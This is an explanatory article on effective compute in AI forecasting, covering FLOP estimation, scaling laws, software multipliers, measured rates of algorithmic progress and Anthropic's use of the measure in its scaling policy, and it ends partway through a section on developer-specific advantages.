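# Effective compute: what it measures, how it is estimated, and how far it could grow before physical limits

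## Compute, scaling laws and orders of magnitude

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use effective compute to express better software, better chips and more chips as a single quantity. "Compute" is the field's word for the computation used to train a system. A system's effective compute is roughly the amount of computation a developer would have needed to build an equally capable system with the software of some reference year. The measure relies on the fact that modern AI systems of the same design improve predictably when developers train them with more compute.

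Most of these systems are large language models. A language model is a neural network, which is in practice a very long series of multiplications and additions. Its adjustable numbers are called parameters. The model takes in and produces text as tokens, which are pieces about the length of a short word. Training adjusts the parameters little by little so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that comes next in the training text.

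### Counting operations

The unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a multiplication or an addition of two numbers. Most of the work in a neural network consists of multiplying an input by a parameter and then adding the product to a running total. Chip makers typically count this pair of operations as two FLOP. The research organisation Epoch AI follows the same convention in *Estimation*, the guide to its database of the compute used for notable AI models.

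FLOP measures an amount of computation, FLOP/s measures a chip's speed, and FLOP/J measures how many operations the chip performs per joule of energy. Since a watt is one joule per second, dividing a chip's speed by its power draw gives its FLOP/J. Today's chips achieve about 10^13 FLOP/J, according to Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025).

The usual rule for counting training compute comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Running a model over one token uses each parameter about once, in one multiplication and one addition, so it costs about 2 FLOP per parameter. Training adds a second pass, backward through the network, which works out how to adjust each parameter and costs about twice as much as the first. The total is 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

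training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

DeepMind's 2022 language model Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the rule gives 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) reports that an earlier model, Gopher, used 5.76 × 10^23 FLOP and that Chinchilla had the same compute budget. For Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, about an eighth too low. At 10^13 FLOP/J, training Chinchilla would take about 16 megawatt-hours, before allowing for idle chips or cooling.

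The rule needs adjusting in two common cases, mixture-of-experts models and long passages. Mixture-of-experts models switch on only part of the network for each token, so only the active parameters count. Long passages matter because the rule omits the compute used by attention, the step in which the model relates each token to the others in view. Kaplan and colleagues could leave it out because they worked with passages of 1,024 tokens. By their formula, attention uses as much compute as everything else once the number of tokens in the passage reaches twelve times the network's width. For a network with a width of 8,192, that happens at about 98,000 tokens.

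When developers do not publish parameter and token counts, researchers can estimate training compute from the hardware instead. OpenAI reported that iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train, equivalent to running one V100 chip for 2,500 days. Epoch AI multiplies the 2,500 days by the 86,400 seconds in a day, the chip's peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and an assumed utilisation of 0.3, which gives 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. The 0.3 is needed because chips are idle for much of a run while data reaches them. Large training runs typically reach 30 to 50 per cent of peak speed.

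Even careful estimates are therefore imprecise. Epoch AI considers its "confident" estimates accurate to within a factor of 3 in either direction, its "likely" ones to within a factor of 10, and its "speculative" ones to within a factor of about 31. Its GPT-4 estimate is "speculative" because it depends on secondhand reports of the model's hardware and training time.

### Number precision

A chip stores each number in a fixed count of bits, and fewer bits mean less precision. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256 and four bits only 16. Neural networks work surprisingly well with less precise numbers, which also take less work to multiply. As in multiplication by hand, each digit of one number is multiplied by each digit of the other, so multiplying two 16-bit whole numbers takes 256 small products, while multiplying two 4-bit numbers takes only 16. The calculation is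 more complicated for floating-point formats, but the saving is of the same kind.

A FLOP figure without a stated precision can mislead by a large factor. Epoch AI's *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* estimates how efficient chips built on today's transistor technology could ever become. Its central figure is about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/J for 4-bit numbers and 2.9 × 10^14 for 16-bit numbers, assuming that energy per operation rises with the square of the precision. These limits differ by a factor of 17, although the physics and the transistors are the same. If a chip's 16-bit efficiency today is compared with the 4-bit limit, more than a factor of ten of the possible improvement comes only from using shorter numbers.

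Most compute statistics don't account for numerical precision. Epoch AI's database adds up operations at whatever precision the developer used, without correction, so a FLOP from 2015 and one from 2025 may be quite different operations. Forethought gives a figure of 10^13 FLOP/J for today's chips without stating the precision alongside it, then compares that figure with a limit it calculates for 8-bit numbers.

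### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its training data or its training compute. The error is usually the loss, which is lower when the model predicts better. Researchers compute the loss by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next.

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that, when compute was allocated efficiently, loss was proportional to compute to the power of −0.050. The relation held across eight orders of magnitude of compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89, a cut of 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times as much compute, or about a million times as much.

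Loss cannot fall to zero, however, because text is partly unpredictable. Hoffmann and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models, put a floor into the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have. The second term is the added loss from limited network size, and the third is the added loss from limited training data. Training compute is about 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade size against data to minimize the sum of these two terms. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, which works out to about 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase in compute into size, and as a result Gopher was trained on about one token per parameter.

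The numbers that Hoffmann and colleagues first published for their formula were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the colours of a published chart and fitted the formula again. The original fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at odds with the paper's own other methods. The fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected version is

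L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it agrees with the 20-to-1 ratio. The table applies it to Chinchilla (second row) and to imaginary models with a tenth, ten times and a hundred times its compute, all at 20 tokens per parameter.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Predicted loss | Loss above the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10^22 | 22 billion | 0.44 trillion | 2.053 | 0.236 |
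| 5.9 × 10^23 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | 0.157 |
| 5.9 × 10^24 | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.104 |
| 5.9 × 10^25 | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.069 |

Each row has ten times the compute of the row above, and each time the avoidable part of the loss falls by about a third. Multiplying compute by the same factor therefore brings the same proportional reduction in avoidable loss, although the absolute reductions shrink, from 0.079 to 0.053 to 0.035. How much a given fall in loss improves a model's skill is a separate question.

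The table also extrapolates, because the models behind the fit had at most about 16 billion parameters. The standard error on the floor alone is 0.03, nearly as large as the last step in the table. The general shape is better supported than the exact values. *Skaling* (2026) reports that the Hoffmann formula still accounts for 99.5 per cent of the variation in one large set of training runs, although a newer formula is mostly better at predicting runs left out of the fit. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on deep learning theory, nonetheless treats scaling laws as local empirical models, because the slope can differ from one experimental setting to another.

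Forecasters therefore count compute in orders of magnitude, or OOMs, each a factor of ten. On this scale, a step from 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP equals one from 10^25 to 10^26, although the second adds 1,000 times as many operations. The scale also suits rough estimates, since an error of a factor of 3 is only about half an OOM.

Epoch AI finds that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, or one OOM about every 19 months. The first model on its list for that trend is a University of Montreal vision network from May 2010, which used 3.5 × 10^14 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the first model to pass 10^26 FLOP, about 11.5 OOMs more, was Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025.

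### Pre-training, post-training and inference

The rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token and the scaling laws above describe pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage, in which the model learns to predict a huge body of text. Post-training follows and includes fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Inference is running the finished model.

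Inference takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, since it needs no backward pass. For a model of Chinchilla's size, that is 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token. Once a model has processed three times as many tokens as it was pre-trained on, running it has used as much compute as pre-training did. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens.

This is why few developers now keep to 20 tokens per parameter. That ratio, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out, is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Meta reportedly trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times the Chinchilla amount, a figure that *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) cites as typical of the change. The 6ND rule puts that run at 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. By the corrected formula, the same budget spent at the 20-to-1 ratio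 would have produced a model of about 229 billion parameters with a slightly lower loss, 0.103 above the floor instead of 0.113. It would also have cost more than three times as much to run for every token, for as long as anyone used it. (Llama's training text differs from Chinchilla's, so these losses are only indicative.)

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, although more compute for the initial training continues to help. They count as "post-training" the practice of letting a model use more compute when it answers, so that it writes out intermediate steps first. It is useful to separate this practice from reinforcement learning, because the developer spends compute on reinforcement learning once, while longer answers take extra compute at every use.

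The shift away from pre-training makes progress harder to measure. Epoch AI's database records fine-tuning compute separately from the main training figure, and according to its Gradient Updates newsletter, there is too little public data on post-training compute to establish a growth trend. The best-documented figures are for pre-training, which accounts for a falling share of recent improvement.

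### Three sources of progress

A FLOP count doesn't capture every improvement. Chinchilla and Gopher had the same compute budget, but Chinchilla scored 67.5 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, which was more than seven percentage points above Gopher. The gap arose because DeepMind had found a better way to divide the same number of operations between model size and training data, not because of the chips. This is an improvement in software, which here includes training methods and data as well as code.

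Progress in AI thus has three sources: better software, more operations per joule from each chip, and more chips, which need more energy to run. Better software gets more capability out of each operation, while the other two supply more operations. Forecasters need a common unit to compare or add these gains, and they need to estimate how far each source can go to work out how much progress remains. Forethought's estimates, which the following sections examine, add up to about 24 OOMs of remaining progress with energy captured on Earth and about 33 with the sun's entire output. The note gives these totals as 23 and 32 because it rounds the parts down before adding them.

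## What effective compute means

Effective compute is training compute times a software multiplier, which is how many times more compute the software of a reference year would need to reach the same capability. On a plot of capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic horizontal axis, the curve for better software lies to the left of the reference year's curve. The horizontal distance between the two curves gives the multiplier.

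In symbols, let P_ref(C) be the capability that the reference software reaches with training compute C, and P_new(C) the capability that the newer software reaches with it. The software multiplier m is the number for which

P_ref(m × C) = P_new(C)

and the effective compute of the new run is m × C. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 1.974 for 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP and 1.921 for ten times as much. If a new training method reached 1.921 with only 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP, its multiplier would be 10, and the run would have an effective compute of 5.9 × 10^24 FLOP relative to Chinchilla's recipe.

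Researchers routinely use the same calculation to compare training methods. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) applies it to optimizers, the rules for adjusting a model's parameters during training. The paper takes the baseline optimizer's final loss at several compute budgets, joins the points with straight lines, and reads off how much compute the baseline would need to match another optimizer's loss. If that loss is lower than any the baseline reached, the paper extends the last line. Estimates that span many years rely much more heavily on such extrapolation, because nobody trains a 2015 design with 10^26 FLOP.

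The two curves need not be parallel, so *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) writes the multiplier as a function of compute and treats any single figure as its value at one point. If the curves aren't parallel, the direction of the comparison also matters. Anson Ho's *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* distinguishes the increase in compute that 2020 algorithms would need to match 2024 performance from the reduction that 2024 algorithms allow at 2020 performance. People often treat these as the same number, but they may differ, especially over long periods. Ho adds that the choice of test and pass mark can change the result. In one analysis of image recognition, the time it took for the required compute to halve varied by a factor of about ten depending on the accuracy chosen.

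A figure for effective compute therefore needs a reference year and a measure of capability, and over long periods it also needs a stated scale.

### Joules and dollars

Physical compute is the number of operations per joule times the number of joules, so

effective compute = software multiplier × FLOP/J × joules

A data centre that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 10^8 joules a second for 8.64 × 10^6 seconds, or 8.6 × 10^14 joules. At a sustained 10^12 FLOP/J, the run performs about 9 × 10^26 FLOP. If its software is ten times better than in the reference year, its effective compute is about 9 × 10^27 FLOP. Multiplying these factors is the same as adding their orders of magnitude, which are 1 for software, 12 for chip efficiency and 14.9 for energy, for a total of 27.9.

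The sustained rate in this example is a tenth of Forethought's figure for today's chips. Utilisation of 30 to 50 per cent explains a factor of two or three of the gap, and cooling and higher number precision could account for the rest. Code that keeps chips busier raises the sustained FLOP/J, so a forecaster who includes that gain in FLOP/J must not count it again in the software multiplier.

Economists and forecasters often count operations by money instead:

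effective compute = software multiplier × FLOP per dollar × dollars

Epoch AI's Direct Approach, a 2023 forecast of advanced AI, used a figure of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar, calculated by spreading the $5,000 price of a leading chip over its working life. At that price, the example run costs about $2.2 billion, excluding electricity.

Either formula can describe the run, but a forecaster who takes one factor from each will get the wrong answer. If a chip maker doubles a chip's speed without changing its power draw or price, both FLOP/J and FLOP per dollar double. A developer with a fixed budget can then do twice as much computation, but a forecaster who multiplies the two gains will report four times as much. If the maker instead halves the price of an unchanged chip, FLOP per dollar doubles but FLOP/J stays the same.

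Dollar costs can also be mistaken for progress in software. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, give figures for training an image classifier to the accuracy of ResNet-50, a well-known network from 2015. The compute required fell tenfold. The dollar cost, in a public contest with the same target, fell from $2,323 to $12.60, a factor of 184. Better chips, cheaper cloud rental and higher utilisation all contributed to the larger figure. (The two figures cover different periods, so dividing one by the other gives only a rough idea of how much these contributed.)

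The version in joules is the right one for physical limits, because physics constrains how many operations can be done per joule and how many joules the sun supplies, but does not set the price of a chip. The version in dollars is more useful for forecasting the next few years, when budgets are the tighter constraint.

### How the idea developed

Hernandez and Brown, both at OpenAI, measured how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the current wave of interest in neural networks. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label 79.1 per cent of the time. For each later network, they multiplied the operations per training image by the number of images the network had processed when it first matched that score. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet.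 It made 22 times fewer passes through the photographs, and each pass took half as many operations.

The result is fairly sensitive to details of the original run. AlexNet was within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes, and if its developers had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold.

They then combined this trend with the growth of compute. Between 2012 and 2018, the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold through better chips and higher spending. Over the same years, software for reaching AlexNet-level performance became 25 times more efficient. Multiplying the two, they estimated that effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. They interpreted this figure by imagining developers scaling up 2012 models to match the systems of 2018, with more compute, parameters and data and some tuning, "but nothing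 more clever than that". They also considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a vast budget, but rejected the question because nobody can observe the answer.

The two factors come from quite different systems. The factor of 300,000 is based on the largest training runs, including that of the game-playing program AlphaZero, while the factor of 25 is based on how much less compute was needed to match a 2012 image classifier. Hernandez and Brown call the estimate speculative. They think 25 is probably too low, partly because the compute needed for a given quality of machine translation fell by a factor of about 60 in three years.

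In the same year, Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* applied algorithmic progress to the compute required instead of the compute available. TAI is transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Cotra estimated how much compute training such a system would take with 2020 algorithms, then lowered the requirement as algorithms improved. Dividing the requirement by m is equivalent to multiplying the available compute by m, so her method and the effective-compute method give the same date if they use the same numbers. Her original median date was around 2050, and it depended a good deal on m. Epoch AI cites an argument by the writer Scott Alexander that this date may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated progress in software.

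Tom Davidson's takeoff model (2022) explicitly models the economic processes that drive software, hardware and spending. The Direct Approach is simpler and extrapolates past trends. It multiplies dollars by FLOP per dollar to get "physical FLOP", then multiplies this by algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP". It predicts transformative AI in the first year that effective FLOP exceeds an estimated requirement. The requirement assumes the algorithms of 2023, but the formula in Epoch AI's appendix starts counting algorithmic progress from 2022. At the model's typical rate of algorithmic progress, this one-year difference changes effective FLOP by a factor of about 2.3.

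Forethought's estimate of 2025 keeps the software multiplier and replaces money with energy, because it asks where progress must eventually stop.

### Effective compute in a safety policy

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, used effective compute to decide when its models needed safety tests under its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of commitments on catastrophic risk. According to the commentary *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, the first version of the policy, from 2023, required an evaluation after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It also required one every three months to track the effects of fine-tuning.

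Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a K-fold increase in effective compute as an improvement on relevant tasks equal to that from scaling up the baseline model's training compute by a factor of K. A fourfold increase since the last comprehensive assessment triggered a new one. Anthropic also used the measure to decide when to pause a training run. If a model required stricter security that was not yet in place, Anthropic would not train others of comparable capability, which it defined as "1x or more in Effective Compute".

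A third, more ambitious use was to define one of the policy's capability thresholds, a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, as two years of average 2018–2024 growth in effective compute within a single year. Anthropic estimated that average at 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2 for training compute, 2.8 for algorithms and 3 for post-training. The threshold was therefore roughly 1,000-fold growth in one year. The post-training factor was an "informal estimate", although it accounts for nearly a third of the growth when counted in orders of magnitude. Elsewhere, the policy uses elapsed time, in six-month intervals, to track post-training improvements because Anthropic had no metric for their effect. Anthropic described effective compute as a fairly new concept and warned that it might replace it.

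Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) keeps the idea behind this threshold but drops the number. The threshold now applies when a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one, but the policy gives no unit for that progress. Anthropic also commits to publishing risk reports on its models every three to six months. It has revised the policy several times since, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026.

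### Running costs, catching up and automated researchers

Effective compute measures what a training run achieves, not how much compute the finished model needs to run. Llama 3, for example, is small for the compute used to train it, so it takes relatively little compute to run. But by the corrected Chinchilla formula, a training run at 20 tokens per parameter could have reached the same loss with about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP instead of 6.3 × 10^24, so Llama 3's software multiplier relative to Chinchilla's recipe was about 0.6.

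Models can also become more efficient to train and to run at the same time. ShuffleNet, an image classifier from 2017, matched AlexNet's accuracy with 21 times less training compute and 18 times less compute to classify each image. In its summary of Hernandez and Brown's work, OpenAI valued the efficiency gains in running models mainly for their economic effects. It also noted that the training figures cover only the final run and leave out the failed experiments and automated searches that may have gone into the design.

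Catching up to the frontier is different from advancing it. Catch-up efficiency is the reduction in compute needed to reach a capability that someone has already reached. A small developer can use it to estimate when it will be able to afford a model as good as last year's best. Frontier progress is the extra capability that better software gives to the largest training runs. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one capability scale, describes a direct way to measure each. For catching up, it starts from the first model within a narrow band of capability and looks for later models in the band that used less compute. For progress at a fixed budget, it starts from a leading model and looks for later, more capable models whose training compute was within a factor of √2 of the original's.

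If the capability curves were parallel, both measurements would give the same multiplier. Even then, a catch-up measurement can begin only once the capability exists. Hernandez and Brown's factor of 44 starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out AlexNet's own gains over earlier systems, which could be large. They suggest that DQN, a 2013 system that learned to play video games, might have needed at least 1,000 times more compute to play Go as well as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program. They think new capabilities probably account for more of the field's progress than later savings in the compute needed to achieve them.

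*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses the same term for a different quantity. The paper models AI systems that do AI research, and it defines effective compute as their physical inference compute multiplied by the research output that each unit of this compute yields on tasks AI can already do. Effective compute is measured in researcher-equivalents. Capability is a separate quantity in the model, defined as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

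Tadepalli separates them because having more researchers doesn't always make up for lower ability. Standard growth models add up research effort, which implies that enough first-year students could outdo a leading AI researcher, and he finds this implausible. If a software improvement halves the compute needed to run a model without making it more capable, effective compute doubles in his sense but stays the same in the training sense. Readers therefore need to know which quantity a paper on automated research is using before they compare its growth rate for effective compute with Forethought's totals.

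### Distilled models

Developers often use distillation, training a small model (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute. Taken at face value, that reduction in compute is a software multiplier of about 33.

But the student could not have existed without the teacher. Together, the two training runs used 103 per cent of BERT's compute, so the gain disappears. Developers can spread the teacher's compute over many students, but they still have to train the teacher once. Epoch AI similarly points out that if the largest model so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can reproduce its abilities with much less compute, but doesn't let a developer who uses 10^25 FLOP go beyond them. Distillation therefore reduces the compute needed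 for every level of capability except the highest, and forecasts of the most capable systems depend on that level.

Distillation saves a lot of compute for anyone who is catching up and has access to a teacher's output, but its multiplier for frontier progress is close to 1. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* leaves distilled models out of its main estimate of software progress for this reason, although it is hard to tell which models are distilled because companies seldom disclose how they trained them. Even leading systems may be partly distilled. For example, OpenAI's o3 may have learned partly from the company's larger GPT-4.5. Adding the known distilled models back changes the estimate only slightly. Training data written by a larger model raises the same problem, because the usual compute count leaves out the compute used to train that larger model.

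### Capabilities the old software could not reach

The definition assumes that the reference software would reach the new capability if developers scaled it up far enough, which is not always true. An old design might level off at a loss of 1.85, for instance because it can't use words from far back in the text. If new software reaches 1.84, no value of m solves the equation. Gundlach and colleagues note this case and call the multiplier undefined, or informally infinite. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise distinguishes two effects of better algorithms, greater efficiency and qualitatively new capabilities.

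An older method may also be able to solve a problem only with an impractical amount of compute. Hernandez and Brown point out that brute-force search could in principle solve many problems that neural networks solve now, so a comparison that reaches far enough back gives an "astronomical" multiplier. In such cases, they recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute. OpenAI's summary compares effective compute to money adjusted for inflation. Price statisticians have the same difficulty with new products, because no sum of money would have bought a smartphone in 1970. They therefore compare prices in neighbouring years and link the results into a chain. Linking short comparisons would keep effective compute finite too, but the total would no longer be the amount of compute that the first year's software would have needed.

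### A new paradigm

Large gains in capability can also go with small measured gains in efficiency. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* models capability as

capability = k × log(training compute) + b

where k is the slope of the curve and better software raises b. Raising b by an amount Δb has the same effect as multiplying compute by e^(Δb/k). The steeper the curve, the smaller the multiplier that corresponds to a given gain in capability.

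Suppose someone finds a new way of building AI in which each doubling of compute adds as much capability as a thousandfold increase does today. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so k is ten times as large. If researchers then make the new systems 100 times more efficient, they add 2 OOMs of effective compute on the new curve. Systems built in today's way would need about 20 OOMs more compute to gain as much capability.

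Both figures follow from the definition and differ only in the reference software. The figure of 20 also assumes that today's curve stays straight over a range far wider than anyone has tested, so it may have no more practical meaning than the comparison with brute-force search. The smaller figure is easier to measure but leaves out most of what happened. An estimate of how many OOMs software can still gain therefore implies a limit on capability only for systems whose curve is about as steep as the reference curve.

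## How fast better software raises effective compute

Estimates of the software multiplier's growth range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year. Almost all are observational, meaning that researchers use data on released models instead of training new ones. They need each model's training compute, release date and a measure of its capability. Some researchers fit a formula that relates the three. Others pick a level of capability and draw a line through the models that reached it with the least compute.

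### A scaling law with the year in it

Most later work takes its baseline from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. They started with the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, in which loss falls as the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D rise. They then assumed that better software acts like a larger model and a larger body of text, and that this bonus grows exponentially with the release year Y:

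N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀))

D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Here Y₀ is the reference year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. The loss becomes

L = E + A/N_eff^α + B/D_eff^β

Training compute is about 6ND, so effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff. The software multiplier is then e^((g_N + g_D) × (Y − Y₀)), which doubles every ln 2/(g_N + g_D) years. Researchers can estimate how much scale helps by comparing models of different sizes from the same year, and how much better software helps by comparing models of similar size from different years.

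Ho and colleagues gathered more than 400 language models tested on WikiText or Penn Treebank, standard collections of text for measuring loss. They could use about 231, which date from 2012 to 2023 and span eight orders of magnitude of training compute. The rest lacked a parameter count, a token count or a comparable score. They tried around 90 versions of the formula and ranked them by how well each predicted the loss of models left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops the floor E, which they could not estimate reliably from the data.

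In this version, effective compute from better pre-training software doubled every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. That is a 2.7-fold gain a year, with an interval of 1.8-fold to 6.3-fold. Pooling the ten best versions gives a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval, 1.5 to 17.6 months. The conference abstract of *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* also gives a wide 90 per cent interval, 2 to 22 months. Epoch AI now quotes the equivalent yearly figures, 1.5-fold to 64-fold, and explains that the interval widened after a data update.

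The method comes from a 2022 study of image recognition by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They found, according to Ho and colleagues' summary, that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy every 9 months. They attributed 25 to 70 per cent of the performance gains to algorithms, 30 to 55 per cent to physical compute and 10 to 30 per cent to larger datasets. Hernandez and Brown measured a 44-fold gain over seven years at a single accuracy target, which works out to a halving about every 15 months. The choice of method therefore changes the estimated halving time by more than half, even for one well-studied task.

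Ho and colleagues extend their trend from 2014 to 2023 and estimate that better software multiplied effective compute by about 22,000. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute grew about 22-billion-fold. Software accounts for 4.3 of the 10.3 orders of magnitude of growth. The software estimate is sensitive to the length of the period, since doubling every 8.4 months gives a factor of 7,400 over nine years and 20,000 over ten. No comparison within the data shows a gain of even 10,000-fold, which is unsurprising because early researchers were unlikely to have trained models with enough compute to show one. The 22,000 figure therefore depends on assuming steady exponential growth.

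In the same fit, switching to the transformer, the 2017 network design on which nearly all present language models are built, was equivalent to a 7.2-fold increase in compute, with an interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate. Dividing compute better between parameters and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues proposed, was equivalent to another 2-fold to 4-fold increase at the scale of the largest models. Ho and colleagues also split the data at each year from 2016 to 2020 to test whether the pace of progress had changed. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but the other splits showed little difference.

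### Estimates from benchmark scores

Loss on a few collections of text is a narrow measure of capability, and Ho and colleagues set out to cover only pre-training. Later studies use benchmark scores, which also reflect some post-training. But the best models often get nearly everything on a benchmark right within a year or two, so one benchmark can't cover a long period.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids this problem by using 1,324 scores to fit a single capability number for each of 179 models and a difficulty for each of 38 benchmarks. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it. The paper then applies the relation described earlier, capability = k × log(training compute) + b, in two steps.

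To find k, the paper compares models of different sizes within one family. These share their training data and methods, so differences in capability should come from compute alone. Only three families, all from Meta, had enough data, and their average k was 0.168. With k fixed, the paper can calculate b for every other model. Among models at the frontier of capability, b rose by 0.297 a year, so efficiency grew by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

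The weak point is k, which is estimated from only 12 models. The Llama 2 family has a k of 0.20, which implies a gain of 4-fold a year, while Llama 3.1 has a k of 0.12, which implies 20-fold. A smaller k means that compute adds less capability, so the calculation gives a larger gain from software. The paper describes the Llama 3.1 result as somewhat suspect but reports no strong reason to exclude it, and its overall range is 1-fold to 50-fold.

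Other ways of estimating k give both lower and higher rates. The slope across all models with known compute gives a k of 0.22 and a gain of only 2.7-fold a year at the frontier of capability. This slope is too steep because later models tend to have both more compute and better software, so it includes the effect of software as well as compute. Fitting compute and release date together by ordinary least squares gives 20-fold a year. That fit includes software explicitly, but it can't reliably separate the two effects because software and compute rise together.

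### Lines through the cheapest models

The alternative is the catching-up measurement described earlier, which needs no formula for how compute produces capability. The researcher takes each model that reached a given level of capability with less compute than any earlier model, and plots its compute on a logarithmic axis against time. The slope of the line through these points gives the yearly gain.

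In an appendix, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does this for ten overlapping bands of capability, each with at least three record-setting models. The gains range from 2-fold to 400-fold a year, with a median of about 10-fold. The paper describes this as less reliable than its main method, because so few models determine each line.

Aaron Scher applied the same approach to more recent data in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. He combined Epoch AI's compute estimates for models from 2023 to 2025 with their results on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which averages scores on several benchmarks. The median slope was 16-fold a year, so the compute needed to reach a given score halved every 2.9 months. A weighted average of the slopes was 1.76 OOMs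 a year, or about 60-fold, with a halving every 2 months.

The median is safer than the weighted average, because Scher chose the weights by judgement and a single extreme slope can pull up an average. Epoch AI points out that one of his capability levels gave a gain of 30,000-fold a year. Such numbers arise when the first model to reach a level is inefficient. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Compounded over twelve months, that is a gain of 5^12, or about 244 million-fold. The gap arose because xAI had used more compute than the best available software required, not because software improved fivefold in a month.

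Selecting the model that used the least compute at each level adds another distortion. If someone underestimates a model's compute by a factor of ten, that model is likely to be selected, and the error counts as progress in software. A model whose compute is overestimated usually isn't selected, unless it was the first to reach the level.

Scher measures how fast models catch up to capabilities already reached, not how fast the frontier advances, so he has no reason to exclude gains from distillation or from training data generated by larger models. He expected a 20-fold gain in the year after his analysis, with an 80 per cent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold.

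### Shared progress and "secret sauce"

All these calculations produce one rate for the whole field. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, separate the progress that developers share from the advantages that particular developers have. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. For each model, they converted the score y to log-odds, ln(y/(1 − y)), and fitted

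log-odds = constant + 0.789 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

Models released in the same one of three periods share a period term, models from the same developer share a developer term, and the remainder is specific to each model. Dividing any of these terms by 0.789 converts it to OOMs of compute. The period term is 0.692 higher in the last period than in the first, so shared progress was worth 0.88 OOMs, equivalent to 7.5 times as much compute.

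The midpoints of these periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain is roughly 3.5-fold a year. This yearly figure assumes steady growth, but the middle period already has a term of 0.702, so all the measured progress came between the first period and the second. For the ten major developers alone, the coefficients imply only a 2.2-fold gain over the whole span, which is not statistically distinguishable from no gain.

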